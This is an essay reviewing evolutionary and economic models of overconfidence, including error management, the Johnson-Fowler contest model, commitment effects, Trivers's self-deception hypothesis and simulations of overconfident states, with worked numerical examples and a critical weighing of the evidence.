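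They argue that Haselton and Nettle blur this distinction by defining the adoption of a belief as "behaving or reasoning as if the corresponding proposition were true". By that definition, a firm that accurately estimates its chance of winning at 30% and bids anyway counts as believing it will win. Error management then becomes a version of expected utility theory, the standard account of choosing the option with the best average result. It explains bold or jumpy behaviour but not false beliefs.

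Several different errors can also produce bold behaviour. A firm that bids too often may overrate its chances, overvalue the contract relative to a failed bid, or wrongly assume that failed bids cost little in its market. McKay and Efferson show that any of these errors makes action more frequent and that one can outweigh another, so even a firm that is pessimistic about its chances may bid too often.

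An experiment can identify a false belief only if people with accurate beliefs would choose differently. McKay and Efferson think that a well-designed study by Wilke and Barrett narrowly misses this standard. Its participants predicted whether the next spot in a computer foraging game would hold food, and they bet on streaks although the sequence was random. Every correct guess earned the same, so unequal payoffs could not explain their bets. But all guesses are equally good in a random sequence, so someone who knew it was random would lose nothing by betting on streaks.

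In a later experiment, Efferson, McKay and Fehr (2020), in *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs*, directly varied the penalties for the two errors. People made more of the errors with the smaller penalty and fewer of those with the larger one, as the threshold rule predicts. A prime meant to trigger a supposedly evolved bias, the tendency to see intentional beings behind events, had no detectable effect on choices. A null result from one prime is weak evidence against evolved biases in general, and this prime did not concern overconfidence. The response to penalties matters more here, because it suggests that people can adjust their thresholds to the stakes without an inherited distortion.

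### The dispute over the contest model

In *On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases* (*Trends in Ecology and Evolution*, 2013), Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues distinguish outcome biases, which lead to worse results than an agent could have had, from cognitive biases, which distort beliefs but can still lead to the best available action. Like van Veelen and Nowak, they object that bias arises in the Johnson-Fowler model because its competitors have no other way to take unequal costs and benefits into account.

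In the model, a competitor facing a rival who is certain to fight gains r − c if it wins and loses c if it doesn't, where r is the value of the resource and c is the cost of conflict. It should therefore claim the resource when its chance of winning is above c/r. For a resource worth four times the cost of conflict, that threshold is 25%, and it is lower still if the rival might back down. An unbiased competitor in the model, however, claims only when it has at least an even chance of winning.

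If competitors also have a second trait, a margin m, and claim against any rival who looks less than m stronger than themselves, then competitor i claims when θ_i + k + m is greater than θ_j + e_i. The two traits affect its payoff only through their sum, k + m. With r/c = 2 and normal errors of size 1, selection pushes that sum to 0.66. An overconfident competitor can reach it, but so can an accurate one with a margin of 0.66, or one that underrates itself by 0.34 and has a margin of 1. Selection therefore determines how boldly competitors act, but their beliefs about their own strength can drift as long as the margin compensates.

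A note in the supplement to Johnson and Fowler's paper equates a biased competitor with a fully informed one that has a "risk premium". The premium is the average payoff that the informed competitor requires before it makes a claim.

Suppose everyone in a population has a bias of 1 and misjudges rivals by exactly 1 in either direction. A rival who looks half a unit stronger is really either 1.5 units stronger, and will fight and win, or half a unit weaker, and will fight half the time and lose. If the two are equally likely, a claim is worth (r − c/2 − c)/2, or r/2 − 3c/4. (The note gives r/4 − 3c/4 because it counts fights against a weaker rival as defeats.) This value is positive when r/c is above 3/2, which is exactly the condition for the overconfident population to be stable. The true value is somewhat higher, because close matches are more common and the rival is therefore more likely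 to be the weaker one. A rival who looks more than one unit stronger really is stronger and is sure to fight, so a claim would only lose c.

An accurate competitor with no preference for risk would therefore claim only against rivals who appear at most one unit stronger. The overconfident competitor does the same, so its behaviour is correct for the stakes.

Johnson and colleagues, writing in the same issue as Marshall's group, accept that knowing some errors do more harm than others is not enough to identify the cause of a bias. A pedestrian who always looks twice before crossing may overestimate the traffic, or may know the odds and look twice because being hit would be so harmful. They argue for false belief on other grounds, including that a bias saves time and effort. People can rarely keep track of how likely their errors are and how much harm they would do. Evolution also proceeds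 by small steps, each of which has to be beneficial, so a population can get stuck with a workable bias because every path to a better solution passes through worse ones.

These limits on brains and on natural selection are real, and they show why a bias might beat a full calculation of expected payoffs, but not why it would beat a fixed margin, which needs no calculation either. The rule "fight anyone who looks at most slightly stronger" is as quick as "fight anyone who looks weaker" combined with an inflated self-image. A fixed margin can also evolve in equally small steps, since within the model a small increase in the margin has the same effect as a small increase in the bias. Ramírez Idárraga (2015), in *Optimal decision-making, plasticity and biases*, a thesis that Marshall supervised, starts from the premise that animals should evolve to behave as if they were Bayesian learners. A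 simple habit can produce such behaviour.

Marshall and colleagues leave open the possibility that selection favours false beliefs, but they want theorists to model how the mind's limits evolve, instead of assuming a limited mind and then showing that bias helps it. McKay and Efferson reach a similar position. In their example, somebody who hears an object approaching does best to estimate its arrival time correctly and get ready early. Expecting the object too soon is second best, and useful if something prevents a correct estimate. They suggest that the neural circuitry for accurate inference might require too many resources, or that a general-purpose mind might have to accept errors in one area to do well in another. The second suggestion fits badly with the common view among evolutionary psychologists that the mind consists of specialised modules that selection can tune separately.

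The critics have the stronger argument. The contest model shows that selection can favour competitors who make bolder claims than an even-odds rule allows. It supports the conclusion that selection favours false beliefs only if we also assume that minds could adjust their self-image more easily than their willingness to act. Neither Johnson and Fowler's model nor the 2013 defence of it provides evidence for that assumption.

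### Optimism outside the models

If optimism evolved as a form of error management, making people more likely to take worthwhile gambles, it should appear mainly where success brings large gains and failure does little harm. In *Born to be Biased?*, the philosopher Jefferson (2017) argues that the evidence on unrealistic optimism (optimism bias) shows no such pattern.

Her conceptual argument begins with a person who has a 20% chance of success and believes it is 40%. If the stakes make the attempt worthwhile at 20%, a realist will make it too. The inflated estimate might still motivate the person by making a sensible risk feel smaller, but then the theory depends on a claim about motivation that does not follow from the possible gains and losses alone.

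Beliefs also predict actions much less reliably in ordinary life than in the standard examples. An animal that takes a stick for a snake moves away, and a competitor in the contest model that believes it is stronger makes a claim. But someone who thinks they are unlikely to be mugged may be avoiding dangerous streets or may see no need to, and the belief alone is not enough to tell which. Without knowing what people do because of their optimism, nobody can add up its harms and benefits.

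Studies of the consequences of optimism have had mixed results. Optimistic founders can keep putting money into a failing business, so their optimism makes failure more expensive. During an influenza outbreak at a college, unrealistically optimistic students reported weaker intentions to take precautions such as washing their hands. Haselton and Nettle had suggested that people who seem too optimistic about their health are really overrating the benefits of their healthy habits, which would encourage those habits, but the influenza study is evidence against this. However, a study of HIV-positive men linked optimism about AIDS to healthier behaviour, although Jefferson has doubts about how it measured optimism.

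Her most telling evidence is about what makes optimism stronger or weaker. People become less optimistic when they have more information, which error management would predict, since the theory applies only under uncertainty. They also become less optimistic when they expect to have to justify their forecasts, which suggests that they had a more realistic view available all along. Optimism grows when people can easily picture a typical victim who is unlike them, such as, for heart attacks, an overweight smoker with a stressful job. It also depends on how common people think an event is. None of these factors is a measure of what someone stands to gain or lose by acting.

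Jefferson grants that harms and benefits might have an effect alongside these influences, and that bad results in one domain don't settle whether a bias is beneficial overall. Optimism could also have helped our ancestors with short-term problems where the right action was obvious. Her argument is weaker against the contest model than against error management as a general theory of optimism, because the contest model concerns people's estimates of their own strength and specifies how they use those estimates. But the contest model also predicts a bias that rises and falls with the stakes, whereas the better-documented pattern in self-assessment depends on difficulty, with people rating themselves above others on easy tasks and below them on hard ones.

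### What happens when the stakes change

The two bidding firms earn the same only while their circumstances stay the same. Suppose a new law raises the loss from a failed bid from 2 million to 12 million, while a winning bid still brings 8 million. A bid is then worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 12/20, or 60%. A bid with a 30% chance loses 6 million on average.

If the accurate firm recalculates, it will stay out. The overconfident firm will go on bidding if it keeps its old rule, and recalculating hardly helps. It also arrives at a threshold of 60%, but it puts its chance at 63%, so it still bids. With the new threshold, it will bid for any contract where its true chance is above 27%. To stop losing money, it would have to correct its beliefs as well as its threshold.

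A firm with accurate beliefs that bid at 20% out of habit would lose exactly as much as the overconfident firm with its old rule. To avoid such losses, a competitor needs both an accurate estimate and a threshold that responds to the stakes. A fixed margin in the contest model provides only the accurate estimate. A single inherited bias has the same weakness within the model, because the best bias changes with the value of the resource.

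Correcting the overconfident firm's belief can also reduce its profit. At the original stakes, suppose an adviser convinces the firm that its chance at a contract is 30% rather than 63%. If it still requires at least a 50% chance, it will stop bidding and give up an average profit of 1 million per contract. The accurate firm already knows the odds and will keep bidding. Correcting a false belief helps only if the agent's decision rule does not depend on the error.

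*Talking the talk, not walking the walk* (2026) takes this interdependence further by proposing that overconfidence evolved together with loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. Loss aversion partly offsets the harm that overconfidence does to decisions. For example, a firm that doubles its odds but also counts every loss twice would bid only when its chance appeared to be at least 4/(8 + 4), or 33%, which corresponds to a true chance of 20%. It would announce inflated expectations and still bid for the right contracts. In this account, overconfidence persists because of its effect on other people, a benefit the contest model leaves out.

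The distinction matters for whether a tendency that was once useful in violent conflict could now be dangerous. Johnson and Fowler suggest that humans may have kept a bias towards overconfidence from a time when fights were less destructive relative to what people could win, and that it may now do harm in personal violence and in war. This would follow if people inherited an inflated view of their own strength, or a fixed readiness to attack. But if they inherited the ability to weigh a prize against the harm they might suffer in fighting for it, more destructive weapons should have made them more cautious.

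## Bluffing, commitment and self-deception

More destructive weapons can also help a competitor whose rivals know that it will not back down. Suppose two states dispute a resource worth 2 units, and a fight would do 1.5 units of damage to each side. The weaker state has a 30% chance of winning but firmly believes that it will win, and its rival can see that it believes this. The rival can expect 0.7 × 2 − 1.5 = −0.1 from a fight, so it does better to give way, and the weaker state gets the whole resource. If a fight would do only 1 unit of damage to each side, the rival could expect 0.4 and would fight.

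In the commitment effect, a competitor gains because rivals adjust to its visible refusal to yield. This effect cannot arise in the Johnson-Fowler model because competitors in it don't see each other's biases.

Commitment can also leave a state worse off. If the rival doesn't notice the weaker state's conviction and presses its own claim, the weaker state can expect 0.3 × 2 − 1.5 = −0.9, compared with 0 if it stays out. Overconfidence benefits the weaker state on average only if the rival notices and yields more than about 31% of the time. When two such overconfident states meet, neither yields, and each loses 0.5 on average.

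### Why small distortions pay

The economist Thomas Schelling discussed the value of commitment in 1960. In *What to Maximize if You Must* (2004), Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel turned the idea into a general result about evolution. They consider players who pursue something other than their true payoff, perhaps because they overrate their prospects, care about status, or feel altruism or spite. In almost every game of the kind they study, and for almost every such distortion, a player earns more with some degree of the distortion than with none.

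A distortion leads a player to make slightly wrong choices, but a small one does little harm because small changes near the best choice hardly affect the payoff. Rivals who see the distortion also change their own behaviour, and even a small distortion can change it noticeably. A small distortion in the right direction therefore brings a net gain, so a population in which successful types spread will not settle on undistorted players.

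The example in Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), *The dynamic evolution of preferences*, can stand for two firms with competing products. Each firm chooses an output, x_i or x_j, and firm i earns

(α − b·x_j − x_i)·x_i

where α measures how strong demand is and b how much the rival's output depresses the firm's price. Take α = 19 and b = 1/2, and suppose that an optimistic firm believes α is 20. Both firms know what the other believes. The payoffs to the firm at the left of each row are then:

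| | Against an accurate firm | Against an optimistic firm |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 57.76 | 55.75 |
| Optimistic | 58.02 | 56.00 |

Two accurate firms each produce 7.6. An optimistic firm facing an accurate one produces 8.13, and the accurate firm cuts its output to 7.47 to avoid depressing its own price further. If the rival had stayed at 7.6, the optimist would have earned 57.51, which is 0.25 less than an accurate firm would have earned. The rival's cut raises the optimist's profit by 0.51, so its mistake leaves it 0.26 better off overall.

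The loss from the mistake grows with the square of its size, so too much optimism is harmful. A firm that overestimated α by 3 would earn 57.04 against an accurate rival, less than the 57.76 that two accurate firms would each earn. Heifetz and colleagues show that the population converges on a bias of b²α/(4 + 2b − b²), which is 1 here. Every firm then earns 56.00, less than if all were accurate.

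The general theorem guarantees only that some distortion is advantageous, and this need not be overconfidence and may be negative. In the same game, spite can evolve if the firms hurt each other and altruism if they help each other, although optimism about one's own returns evolves in both cases. The proof also assumes that players can adjust their choices by small amounts. When the only options are to fight or stay out, a slight bias may not change anyone's decision.

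The commitment effect also does not require a false belief. The optimistic firm behaves exactly like one that knows α is 19 but values each unit it sells at 1 more than it earns from it, perhaps because its managers enjoy running a large firm. Heifetz and colleagues note that their theorem also covers a player who hires somebody with different preferences to play the game. A company with accurate beliefs could therefore gain by appointing an overconfident manager, as long as its competitors know about the manager's overconfidence.

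### Distortions that rivals cannot see

A rival can react only to a distortion it knows about. Heifetz and colleagues let a share ρ of meetings take place between players who cannot observe each other's types and know only how common each type is. The bias that evolves is then

2(1 − ρ)b²α / (8 + 4b − 2b² − ρb³)

In the example, it falls from 1 to 0.50 if half of all meetings are unobserved, and to 0.10 if nine in ten are. It disappears if no rival ever sees the bias. The optimist still makes its mistake in every meeting, but the mistake influences fewer rivals.

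Heifetz and colleagues find that distortions still survive when players see each other's type with a limited random error. But a distortion has to show in some way that is hard to fake, such as past behaviour or body language. Rivals would ignore a firm that merely called itself optimistic, because accurate firms would gain by making the same claim.

Another objection is that newcomers can invade a population that has become inefficient. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* explains that they can do so by copying the usual behaviour towards everyone else while cooperating among themselves. In the optimistic population, newcomers could produce 8 against the incumbents and earn 56.00 like everyone else, but produce only 6.33 against each other and earn 60.17. They would have to recognise each other, however, and a more complicated strategy takes more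 effort to learn and carry out. The commitment result is therefore most likely to hold where competitors can see each other's character but can't easily form such a group.

### Trivers's hypothesis

A competitor might try to get the benefits of confidence by bluffing, as some animals do. Ronay, Maddux and von Hippel (2022), in *The Cocksure Conundrum*, describe male fig wasps with mandibles 50% larger than expected for their body size. These males get into fewer fights and mate more often than typical males, but they do badly and suffer more injuries when they have to fight.

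Human bluffers risk giving themselves away through nervousness, hesitation or a strained voice. The biologist Robert Trivers proposed that self-deception evolved because people who believe their own exaggerations have nothing to hide and so are more convincing. If he is right, a false belief has an advantage over accurate beliefs combined with bold decisions. The contest model could not establish this advantage.

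Von Hippel and Trivers (2011) set out the theory at length and argued that unwarranted confidence brings many social advantages. According to *Show me someone without an ego, and I'll show you a loser*, they also acknowledged that nobody had tested whether people deceive themselves more when trying to deceive others.

Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019) ran such a test in *Deception and Self-Deception*. They gave 288 people in Munich an intelligence test and sorted them into groups of four. They told half the participants that they could earn €15 by persuading an interviewer that they had scored in the top two of their group, and told the others nothing about interviews. All participants then privately estimated their chance of being in the top two, with payment that rewarded honest answers.

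Two of every four people are in the top two, so accurate answers would average 50%. The uninformed participants gave 57.8% on average, and those expecting an interview gave 62.0%. This difference is barely significant (p = 0.049), and it is not significant at the 5% level without one unusually pessimistic participant. But a second experiment with 400 people found a larger gap, 60.8% against 54.4%, and the two samples together give strong evidence of an effect. Expecting to have to persuade somebody seems to raise people's private confidence by about five percentage points.

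The researchers then tested whether confidence makes people more persuasive. Confident people may differ from others in other ways, such as being more outgoing, so the researchers varied confidence at random. They showed each contestant a ball drawn from a virtual urn of 20, of which 15 were black if the contestant was in the top two and 15 were red otherwise. Each contestant therefore had a one-in-four chance of seeing a misleading ball, which made those who saw one more or less confident than others who had done equally well.

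In each interview, the contestant said one sentence, stating their chance of being in the top two. Interviewers earned more if they judged the contestants accurately. Each additional percentage point of private confidence raised the interviewer's estimate by 0.32 points. Most of the effect remained when Schwardmann and van der Weele controlled for the contestant's stated number, so voice and manner seem to matter too.

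Together, the two results suggest that five additional points of confidence would raise an interviewer's estimate by less than two points. This modest benefit could still decide a close competition, and a longer conversation might increase it.

Some interviewers first received a short tutorial on spotting lies. If self-deception helps people avoid detection, as Trivers argued, sincere confidence should help more with these interviewers, and the researchers predicted that it would. But the estimated effect was −0.25 and not significantly different from zero. The estimate is too imprecise to show that confidence backfired, though it doesn't support the idea that self-deception protects people from skilled observers.

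Soldà and colleagues (2020) also found that people overestimated their performance more when they expected to persuade others, and that the added confidence made them more persuasive. Participants could look for information about how they had done, and they searched in ways that tended to bring good news. People may therefore deceive themselves partly by avoiding unwelcome information.

Other evidence concerns the confidence people express, which may differ from what they believe. In an experiment reported in *Self-Confidence and Strategic Behavior* (Charness, Rustichini and van de Ven, 2013), men overstated their confidence when this could deter rivals from competing. Both men and women understated it when they stood to gain from attracting rivals. People can evidently adjust the confidence they display to the situation, and appearing weak is sometimes more useful than appearing strong.

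### Status and exposure

Confidence may also win over allies and superiors, who can grant a person status without a contest. Anderson and colleagues tested this in the six studies of *A status-enhancement account of overconfidence* (2012). In the first three, overconfident people gained higher status in their groups over both short and longer periods. The fourth traced this to their behaviour. Justified and unjustified confidence look much the same to others, because people express both through strong opinions and a calm, relaxed manner.

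In the fifth study, people who wanted status more were more overconfident. *Desire for status is positively associated with overconfidence* (2026), a replication and extension of that study, found the same association. The association alone can't establish that wanting status causes overconfidence, but the persuasion experiments make a causal link more plausible because they randomly varied the incentive.

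Burks and colleagues compared this social explanation with two others, using 1,016 people's judgements of how they had ranked on two cognitive tests. They report in their abstract, quoted in the blog post *Overconfidence Signals*, that the judgements fit neither rational updating nor the theory that people protect a flattering self-image. Contrary to the self-image theory, people with high opinions of themselves were no less likely to seek further information about their skill. Personality traits were strongly related to the judgements in a pattern that suggested social signalling.

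Kennedy and colleagues found in 2013 that people still gave overconfident individuals higher status after receiving clear information about how those individuals had really performed. If that status had depended on a mistaken impression, it should have fallen. Overconfident people might keep their position because others like their manner, or because nobody takes their exaggeration for a deliberate lie.

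The risk of exposure deters some people from showing overconfidence. Schwardmann and van der Weele cite a 2015 study by Thoma in which men lowered their stated confidence to seem more likeable when others could observe how overconfident they were. Ronay and colleagues argue that ancestral life limited overconfidence better than modern organisations do, because people now move between groups more easily and answer less often for their failures. They point out that companies tend to choose overconfident chief executives even though such leaders are more likely to make investments that destroy value.

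These findings are about status, which a group can grant at little risk to itself. A fight exposes a bluffer more harshly, as happens with the fig wasps.

### Bluffing and overconfidence on a network

In the network simulations by Li and colleagues, each player has a fixed true ability γ between 0 and 1. It believes its ability is γ + α, where α is its overconfidence, and displays an ability of γ + β, where β is its bluff. Both α and β lie between 0 and 1 in most of the simulations. A player claims a resource if its believed ability is greater than its rival's displayed ability minus δ, which is the same for every player. A positive δ makes the whole group more willing to fight, and a negative δ makes it more timid.

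Suppose player A has a true ability of 0.5, overconfidence of 0.3 and a bluff of 0.6, so it believes its ability is 0.8 and displays 1.1. Player B has a true ability of 0.7, overconfidence of 0.2 and no bluff, so it believes its ability is 0.9 and displays 0.7. If δ is 0, A claims the resource because 0.8 is more than 0.7, and B stays out because 0.9 is less than 1.1, so the weaker player takes the resource. If δ is 0.5, B compares its 0.9 with only 0.6, so it fights and A loses.

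A player that loses a fight has revealed its true ability. With probability p, the modellers then punish it by resetting its overconfidence and bluff to the lowest levels in the population. All other players compare themselves with a random neighbour and tend to copy the traits of neighbours with higher payoffs. Whether the two traits spread depends mainly on δ and p:

| Group's readiness to fight (δ) | Chance of punishment (p) | Result |
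|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | Any | Bluffing and overconfidence both rise to the maximum |
| 0 | 0 | Weak bluffers disappear first, then players with little overconfidence; high levels of both take over |
| 1 | 1 | Overconfidence almost disappears; bluffing also falls to a minimum if players have four neighbours and the prize is large, but less so with eight or sixteen |

Between these extremes, when the prize is worth 2.5 times the cost of a fight, a greater readiness to fight strongly reduces both traits, while more frequent punishment reduces them only slightly. With full punishment, the population never becomes uniform. Modest players coexist with others who bluff heavily and are moderately overconfident, because those who escape a lost fight can still prosper.

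Bluffing always reaches a higher level than overconfidence, because a bluff helps directly by keeping rivals away, while overconfidence only leads a player to make more claims. Both traits are stronger among more able players, who get more resources unopposed and win more of their fights. Bluffing is even more common on networks where a few players have very many neighbours.

The traits spread in this order because overconfidence in this model is partly a correction for other players' bluffs. If everyone bluffs by 0.6, an accurate player sees every rival as 0.6 stronger than it is and backs down far too often. An overconfidence of 0.6 exactly cancels this error when δ is 0, because a player then makes a claim only if it is the stronger one. Overconfidence would be unnecessary if players subtracted the usual exaggeration from what they saw.

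The punishment is also odd because it falls on everyone who loses a fight, including honest players who were merely weaker, and it changes their traits directly instead of reducing their payoffs. Part of the decline in overconfidence therefore follows from the rule itself. The simulations are good evidence that bluffing depends on rivals' reluctance to fight, but they cannot show whether it would survive among competitors who know that everybody exaggerates.

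### Why listeners do not simply discount confident claims

Since overconfidence is so common, listeners should learn to discount what confident people say, and if they did so correctly, exaggeration might seem pointless. Dawson and de Meza (2026), in *Why overconfidence so often leads to success in life*, regard this as a gap in Trivers's account. To fill it, they compare self-belief to a peacock's tail, which is reliable evidence of health because only a healthy bird can carry the burden of a large one. High self-belief leads to bad decisions, but able people make fewer of them and the results are less harmful. For example, a novice driver who feels like an expert is more likely to crash than a nearly expert driver with the same belief.

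A small example shows how overconfidence can survive correct discounting. Suppose listeners subtract 10 points from everyone's self-rating, and each point of ability they credit a person with is worth 1 to that person. Acting on an inflated self-rating costs the square of the excess, divided by 20. Somebody with a true ability of 50 then has these options:

| Self-rating | Listeners' estimate | Cost of bad decisions | Net benefit |
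|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 60 | 50 | 5 | 45 |
| 70 | 60 | 20 | 40 |

The best choice is to overrate oneself by 10 points, which is what listeners assume people do. An accurate person would therefore come across as worse than they are. As de Meza says in the University of Bath's *Why evolution made us overconfident*, "unless you are overconfident, you will be underestimated." Listeners can still learn from self-ratings because larger exaggerations carry larger penalties. To pass for a 60, a person has to claim to be a 70, which carries a penalty of 20 for someone with an ability of 50 but only 5 for someone who really is a 60. Without a penalty, everyone would claim as much as possible, and listeners would learn nothing.

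Loss aversion is the other half of the theory in *Talking the talk, not walking the walk*, and it complicates this story. A person who talks boldly but avoids every risky decision escapes the harm that makes the boldness credible. Dawson and de Meza reply that such caution, though hidden from others, cannot remove the harm entirely, because that would require a different degree of caution for courtship, trading, starting a business and every other situation, and the mind cannot manage so many adjustments.

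In the example, suppose hidden caution halves the losses from bad decisions. The first person to have it could claim a 70, pass for a 60 and lose only 10, for a net benefit of 50 instead of 45, so hidden caution would spread. But once everyone had it, people would overrate themselves by 20 points, listeners would subtract 20, and the net benefit would fall to 40. Dawson and de Meza conclude that people do better with both biases than with neither. That cannot be true in this example, where signalling only uses up resources. It could be true if society gains from putting able people in positions where ability matters most, and their theory assumes that being seen as able is worth more to able people.

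The theory also predicts that people with higher self-belief perform better and yet are more overconfident. The Dunning-Kruger effect appears to contradict this, because the lowest scorers in those studies overestimate themselves most. But some low scorers were unlucky on the test, which makes them look overconfident. Dawson and de Meza reanalysed a replication with several thousand participants, allowing for chance in both scores and predictions. They found that people with high expectations performed better and were also more overconfident overall. The better performance would be expected whenever people have some knowledge of their own ability. The greater overconfidence is better evidence for the theory, though it could have causes unrelated to signalling.

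Dawson and de Meza answer the objection about discounting. Even when listeners know that everybody exaggerates and correct for it accurately, each person can still have a reason to exaggerate. The theory is less secure in explaining why people sincerely believe their exaggerations. Only sincere believers make the harmful mistakes, so a conscious bluffer who imitated them perfectly would get the same respect without making them. Listeners can prevent this only if they can tell belief from pretence. Most people are poor at this, according to research on lie detection, and in the Munich experiment, interviewers with some training in lie detection gave no additional credit to sincere confidence.

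## Overconfident states: a simulation, a wargame and the record of wars

Armies often fight battles that both sides expect to win, although at most one can be right. Wrangham (1999) argued in *Is military incompetence adaptive?* that such mistakes may come from a useful kind of self-deception. He distinguished raids, in which only one side can assess the other, from battles, in which both can. Raiders seem to judge their targets accurately and suffer little harm, whereas both sides in a battle often overrate their chances.

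Wrangham proposed two ways in which false confidence could help an army win. It might suppress thoughts and feelings that weaken performance, which would help in both raids and battles. Or it might make a bluff more convincing, as in Trivers's theory. This would help only in battles, because the victims of a raid have no time to respond to a bluff. Johnson, Wrangham and Rosen (2002) compared the two hypotheses using data mainly from the Second World War and the Arab-Israeli wars. The data fitted the bluffing hypothesis better but did not rule out other explanations.

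Chance errors are one of those explanations. Two unbiased players in the Johnson-Fowler model fight only when both believe they are stronger, which still happens in 17% of meetings in the worked case. Mutual optimism is therefore common in battles even if nobody is biased on average. It should be rarer in surprise attacks, because the victim never decides whether to fight. This difference could produce the contrast between raids and battles without any bluffing.

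### A world of fifty states

Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman (2011), in *Fortune Favours the Bold*, looked for advantages of overconfidence that don't depend on bluffing or better performance. They built an agent-based model, a computer simulation in which many actors follow fixed rules. The actors are states that always see each other's true strength, so none can bluff, and a confident state fights no better than a timid one with the same resources.

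Fifty states share a grid of 30 by 30 provinces, so each begins with 18 provinces on average. Every state has a confidence factor α. A state with resources R believes that it has αR, so a state with α = 2 thinks it is twice as strong as it is. The starting values of α come from a log-normal distribution with a median of 1, so half the states begin underconfident and half overconfident. About 8% overrate themselves more than fourfold.

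In each round, all the states go through five steps:

1. Each state collects one unit of resources from every province it holds and adds it to its stock, which starts at ten units per province.
2. It estimates its chance of beating each neighbour. It attacks the neighbour it is most likely to beat, provided that this chance is above an attack threshold w, normally 0.5.
3. It divides its resources among all its wars, including those that others started, in proportion to the size of each opponent.
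4. Chance decides each war, with odds that depend on the resources the two sides have committed.
5. The winner takes one adjacent province from the loser, chosen at random. If a state loses its capital, its remaining provinces become independent, and so do any provinces that a defeat cuts off from the capital. These new states inherit the old state's α.

In the fourth step, an attacker's chance of winning depends on r, its share of all the resources committed to that war. The odds are even when r is 0.5, and a parameter k, normally 5, sets how decisive an advantage is. A standard logistic curve with these properties is

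p = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(r − 0.5)))

On this curve, an attacker with 60% of the committed resources wins 62% of the time, and one with 75% wins 78% of the time. The examples below use the same curve.

Suppose a state has 100 units of resources and its weakest neighbour has 150. Its true chance of winning is 38%, so an unbiased state would not attack. A state with α = 2 believes it has 200 units, puts its chance at 59%, and attacks. Its odds in the war still depend on its actual 100 units. States know how resources translate into odds, but they cannot foresee whether a third state will force them or their opponent to fight on a second front.

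Overconfident states usually took over. Johnson and colleagues tested 162 combinations of settings, running each 50 times. They varied the size of the grid, whether it had edges, the number of states, how decisive wars were and the initial spread of confidence. The median confidence factor at the end was above 1 in every combination, and these medians averaged 1.61 and ranged from 1.05 to 3.09. Fighting itself carried no penalty in any of these runs.

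A factor of 1.61 is fairly moderate, since almost a third of the states start with a higher one under the default settings. States with extreme confidence did badly. A median of 1.05 from 50 runs is too close to 1 to mean much alone, but if confidence had made no difference, about half of the 162 medians should have been below 1. Overconfidence therefore does give states an advantage in this model, though the size of the advantage depends a good deal on the settings.

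### Why the bold states won

With the normal threshold of 0.5, an unbiased state seems to decide correctly. A victory gains one province and a defeat loses one, so an attack gains territory on average only if the chance of winning is above half. Unlike in the Johnson-Fowler model, this threshold already suits the stakes, and overconfidence only adds wars against stronger neighbours.

According to Johnson and colleagues, these extra wars can still benefit overconfident states, partly because fighting more often gives them more chances to win, which they call the lottery effect. Many overconfident states overreach and disappear, but a few win several wars in a row and become large.

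In a simplified example, a bold state starts with 3 provinces and keeps fighting wars at even odds, each for one province, until it has either 30 provinces or none. It has a 10% chance of reaching 30, so nine out of ten such states disappear. The average final territory of all the bold states, including those that disappear, is still 3 provinces, the same as a peaceful state that nobody attacked. But every large state is bold, so an observer who saw only the large states would conclude that boldness multiplies territory by ten.

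Fighting more wars does not help a state that loses territory on average in each one. If the chance of winning each war falls from 50% to 45%, only about 0.2% of bold states reach 30 provinces, and the average bold state ends with 0.06 provinces. To spread, bold states need their odds to improve as they expand. In the simulation, a larger state collects more resources each round, so early victories make later ones easier and deprive rivals of those resources.

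The rules also limit the harm of overconfidence. A state that overestimates its own strength overestimates its chance against every neighbour, so it still picks the weakest one as its target. Its bias changes its decision only when no neighbour is weaker than it is. Such a state is already an attractive target, and staying peaceful may only delay a war that a stronger neighbour is about to start.

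Overconfident states also benefit from attacking the same victim at the same time. Suppose a state with 100 units has two neighbours with 60 each. Either neighbour alone would have a 35% chance of winning. If both attack, the victim has to send 50 units to each front, and each attacker's chance rises to 56%. Unbiased neighbours don't attack, because each considers only its own odds against the victim's full strength. Neighbours with α above 1.67 overestimate their own strength enough that both attack, which gives them the advantage of an alliance without planning one.

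An accurate state could get the same benefit if it could anticipate the other attack, so this part of the advantage comes from a limit on what the states can calculate, much as in the contest model.

### Attack thresholds and war costs

The remaining reason is that cautious states miss opportunities, which matters most when the attack threshold is high. If states require a 70% chance of success, an unbiased state attacks only neighbours with less than half its resources, and passes up many wars that it would probably win. A state with α = 2 attacks almost any neighbour weaker than itself. Its overconfidence offsets the overly cautious threshold, so it behaves much like an unbiased state with a threshold of 50%.

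With a low threshold, such as a 30% chance of winning, unbiased states attack neighbours up to twice as strong as themselves and usually lose. A state that believes it has only half its true strength avoids these wars. Johnson and colleagues report that thresholds below 0.5 favour underconfidence and produce a more peaceful world, while thresholds above 0.5 favour overconfidence even more than the standard setting does. They consider high thresholds more realistic because states tend to be reluctant to attack without a clear advantage in power, and in the model this reluctance helps overconfident states.

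As in the contest model, accurate states could do just as well by attacking at lower odds. A state with α = 1.61 and a threshold of 0.5 attacks neighbours even when its true chance of winning is only 0.36, and an accurate state with a threshold of 0.36 would start the same wars. Johnson and colleagues argue that overconfidence is a better mechanism than aggression, which ignores the odds, or risk-taking, which they say requires extensive and accurate information. But every state in the simulation already knows its neighbours' true resources and how these determine the odds, so an accurate state with a lower threshold would need no more information than an overconfident one.

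Johnson and colleagues added losses from fighting to test how far the advantage of overconfidence depends on wars doing little damage. Each side loses resources equal to a share q of what its opponent commits. If q is 0.2 and a state with 100 units attacks one with 200, the attacker loses 40 units, or 40% of its strength, while its opponent loses 20 units, or 10%. Losses are therefore proportionally heaviest for a state that attacks a stronger one, which is the mistake overconfident states make. As q rises, the median confidence of the survivors falls, and overconfident states prevail only while q is relatively low. Johnson and colleagues expect them to prevail at higher values of q if the attack threshold is also higher or if the prize is worth more than the loser gives up.

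They add that political leaders often gain from a war without bearing its losses, so those losses may do little to deter them. Hunt, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *The evolution of democratic peace in animal societies*, provide a way to calculate the effect. In their version of the Hawk-Dove game, whole groups fight, and leaders and followers may share the results unequally. In their main example, 30% of each group's members are leaders, and the harm from losing a fight is twice the value of the resource. Each leader gets 22% more of the gains than a follower does and bears 18% less of the losses. Their equations imply that groups play Hawk 66% of the time when leaders decide and 44% when followers do. With equal shares, the figure would be 50%.

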